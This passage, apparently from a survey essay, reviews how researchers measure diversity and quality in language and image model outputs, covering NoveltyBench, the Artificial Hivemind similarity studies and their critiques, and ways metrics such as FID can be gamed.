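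The model answers each prompt ten times. A classifier trained on 1,000 pairs of answers labelled by the researchers decides whether two answers are equivalent, meaning that a person who had seen one would gain little from the other. The program sorts the answers into groups by comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group and starting a new group if none matches. The number of groups is the model's distinct score.

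A second score also takes quality into account. It assumes a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · new_i · u_i

Here k is the number of answers, u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, and new_i is 1 if answer i differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8. Ten equivalent answers of quality 8 then have a utility of 1.8, while ten different answers of the same quality have a utility of 8. One different answer among the equivalent ones adds 1.4 if it comes second but 0.2 if it comes last.

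These are some of the results for models from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Different answers out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but many were probably poor, since its utility was lower than the much larger Llama's. Among the Gemma models, the small one scored highest on both variety and utility.

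Eight people answered the 100 selected prompts, and their answers varied more than most models' did. All eight worked or studied at one institution, so a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs, so its errors could distort low scores. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers one time in five, a model that always gave the same answer in different words would still score about 2, so small differences between low-scoring models mean little.

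### How alike are chat models' answers?

NoveltyBench tests one model at a time, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also compared models with one another. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and computed the similarity of the answers' embeddings. In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity of the model's answers to one another was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

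A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 found for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

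Much, but not all, of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for different ideas. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

A proper baseline would be human answers to the same requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the result could reflect either mode collapse or an accurate imitation of people. The researchers collected a few human answers through crowdsourcing but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

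Human comparisons do exist for standard creativity tests. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on AI and legal judgment, Wenger and Kenett found language models' answers to such tests substantially more alike than people's, even after controlling for differences in the structure of the answers. Together with the NoveltyBench results, this finding is better evidence of a real lack of variety than the similarity scores alone.

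Researchers disagree about what causes the similarity between a model's answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, compared a Llama 3 model before and after its training as a chat assistant. After this training, the average number of different answers out of ten fell from 8.13 to 2.58, and average quality rose from 1.28 to 7.62. The original model's low quality suggests that many of its answers differed because they were bad.

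Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn their preferred answers earlier, from the original training text. They fine-tuned a Llama model on about a thousand examples that taught it how to answer requests and phrase a metaphor, but included none of the test topics. The model still preferred particular comparisons for most topics. Adding one example with its favourite comparison for a topic raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%, while adding one example with an odd food metaphor had no effect. They conclude that this kind of training can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That conclusion is too strong, because the model did learn the food metaphor for time from five to seven copies.

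Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared five families of mostly small models released between 2024 and 2026. Different models moved 10% closer together when compared by embeddings of whole answers, but 9.6% further apart when their answers were matched sentence by sentence. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

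People also rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The correlation with these ratings was 0.606 for sentence matching and 0.417 for whole-answer embeddings, so the sentence-level result deserves at least as much weight as the whole-answer result. The model families changed in size and design over the period, so the cause of the trends is unclear.

### What papers report now

Researchers have mostly responded by reporting more measures. *D5P4* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make diffusion language models write more varied text. For open-ended writing, it reports perplexity and MAUVE alongside Self-BLEU, two versions of distinct-n and embedding similarity, and for mathematics, whether at least one of several attempts is correct.

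Studies of chat models often combine model judges with NoveltyBench, as Li and colleagues do. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which trains models to be more creative, also uses NoveltyBench's 100 selected prompts. NoveltyBench may be the closest thing to a common diversity test for chat models, although many papers add their own measures.

| Paper | Quality or fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
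| Lys and colleagues | Perplexity, MAUVE, correctness | Self-BLEU, distinct-n, embedding similarity |
| Li and colleagues | Model judges, correctness | NoveltyBench, distinct-4, solutions within many attempts |
| Wang and colleagues | Two automatic measures, human ratings | Eleven automatic measures, human ratings |
| Qiu and colleagues | None | 25 measures of similarity |

These lists still contain names with more than one meaning. Ito and colleagues point out that "Self-BLEU", a measure of the variety in a set of samples, can also mean the overlap between a system's input and its output, which is unrelated.

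Work on synthetic data still compares collections of text, because the aim is often to replace a real corpus that researchers can't share. The papers on private and sensitive text discussed earlier use MAUVE or a Fréchet distance. When the data is meant to train another model, researchers can also measure that model's accuracy, as in the experiment with synthetic maths problems. This tests usefulness directly, but only for the model and task they tried.

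### For and against a single standard

The best argument for a standard is that it would make results from different papers comparable. At present, a reader can seldom tell whether a new generator is better than last year's or was just measured with more samples and a different network. A developer choosing among hundreds of versions of a model also needs some way to rank them. Su and colleagues recommend choosing a diversity measure to suit the purpose, but they name Graph Entropy as the best single choice for anyone with no particular purpose.

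Of 67 benchmark papers at two recent conferences, more than 90% scored a single answer per prompt. Zhang and colleagues also argue that this encourages developers to perfect that answer and neglect the alternatives. Their utility score combines quality and novelty in one number so that a model cannot do well by repeating one good answer.

Wang and colleagues argue that no single measure gives a complete evaluation of open-ended text. They plot each of their 11 diversity measures against each of two quality measures, which gives 22 comparisons. Qiu and colleagues object to relying on embedding similarity because it hides changes in opposite directions. Others have objected to FID and MAUVE for the same reason, that one number doesn't show which fault a generator has. But a single number is hard to avoid altogether, and even Wang and colleagues summarise their results as a 21.3% joint improvement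 in diversity and quality.

A more serious objection is that these measures can be gamed. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes an experiment that started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of real photographs. The images remained unrecognisable, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 of a second set of real photographs. The kernel distance KID didn't reveal the problem either. This is an extreme case, because the program adjusted the images to match the photographs used for scoring, which an ordinary generator does not do.

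Developers have nevertheless begun to train on FID itself. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) rewards an image generator for each image that would lower the FID of its overall output. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) uses Fréchet distances as a training objective and reports an FID of 0.72 for a generator that produces an image in one step. A measure based on several other networks still showed significant gaps in quality, although the FID alone would suggest that generating ImageNet pictures is nearly a solved problem. The training produced a much faster generator, so optimising a measure can be useful even when the final score overstates the progress.

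For text, *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) makes a similar case against measures that need no human-written answer. These measures in effect use one model to grade another. A developer can search for the output that the grader scores highest, and the grader gives higher scores to models similar to itself, sometimes ranking their output above better text written by people. The paper recommends using such measures to diagnose a model's behaviour, not to track progress on a task. Its examples are translation and summarisation, but the argument also applies to model judges and to generative perplexity.

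Researchers could make their papers comparable without agreeing on a single score. If they used the same prompts, sample sizes and embedding network, readers could compare fidelity and diversity separately across papers. A shared set of scores would be harder to game than one score, though developers could still tune for all of them. It would also let users decide how much variety they need, which is likely to be more for brainstorming than for answering factual questions.
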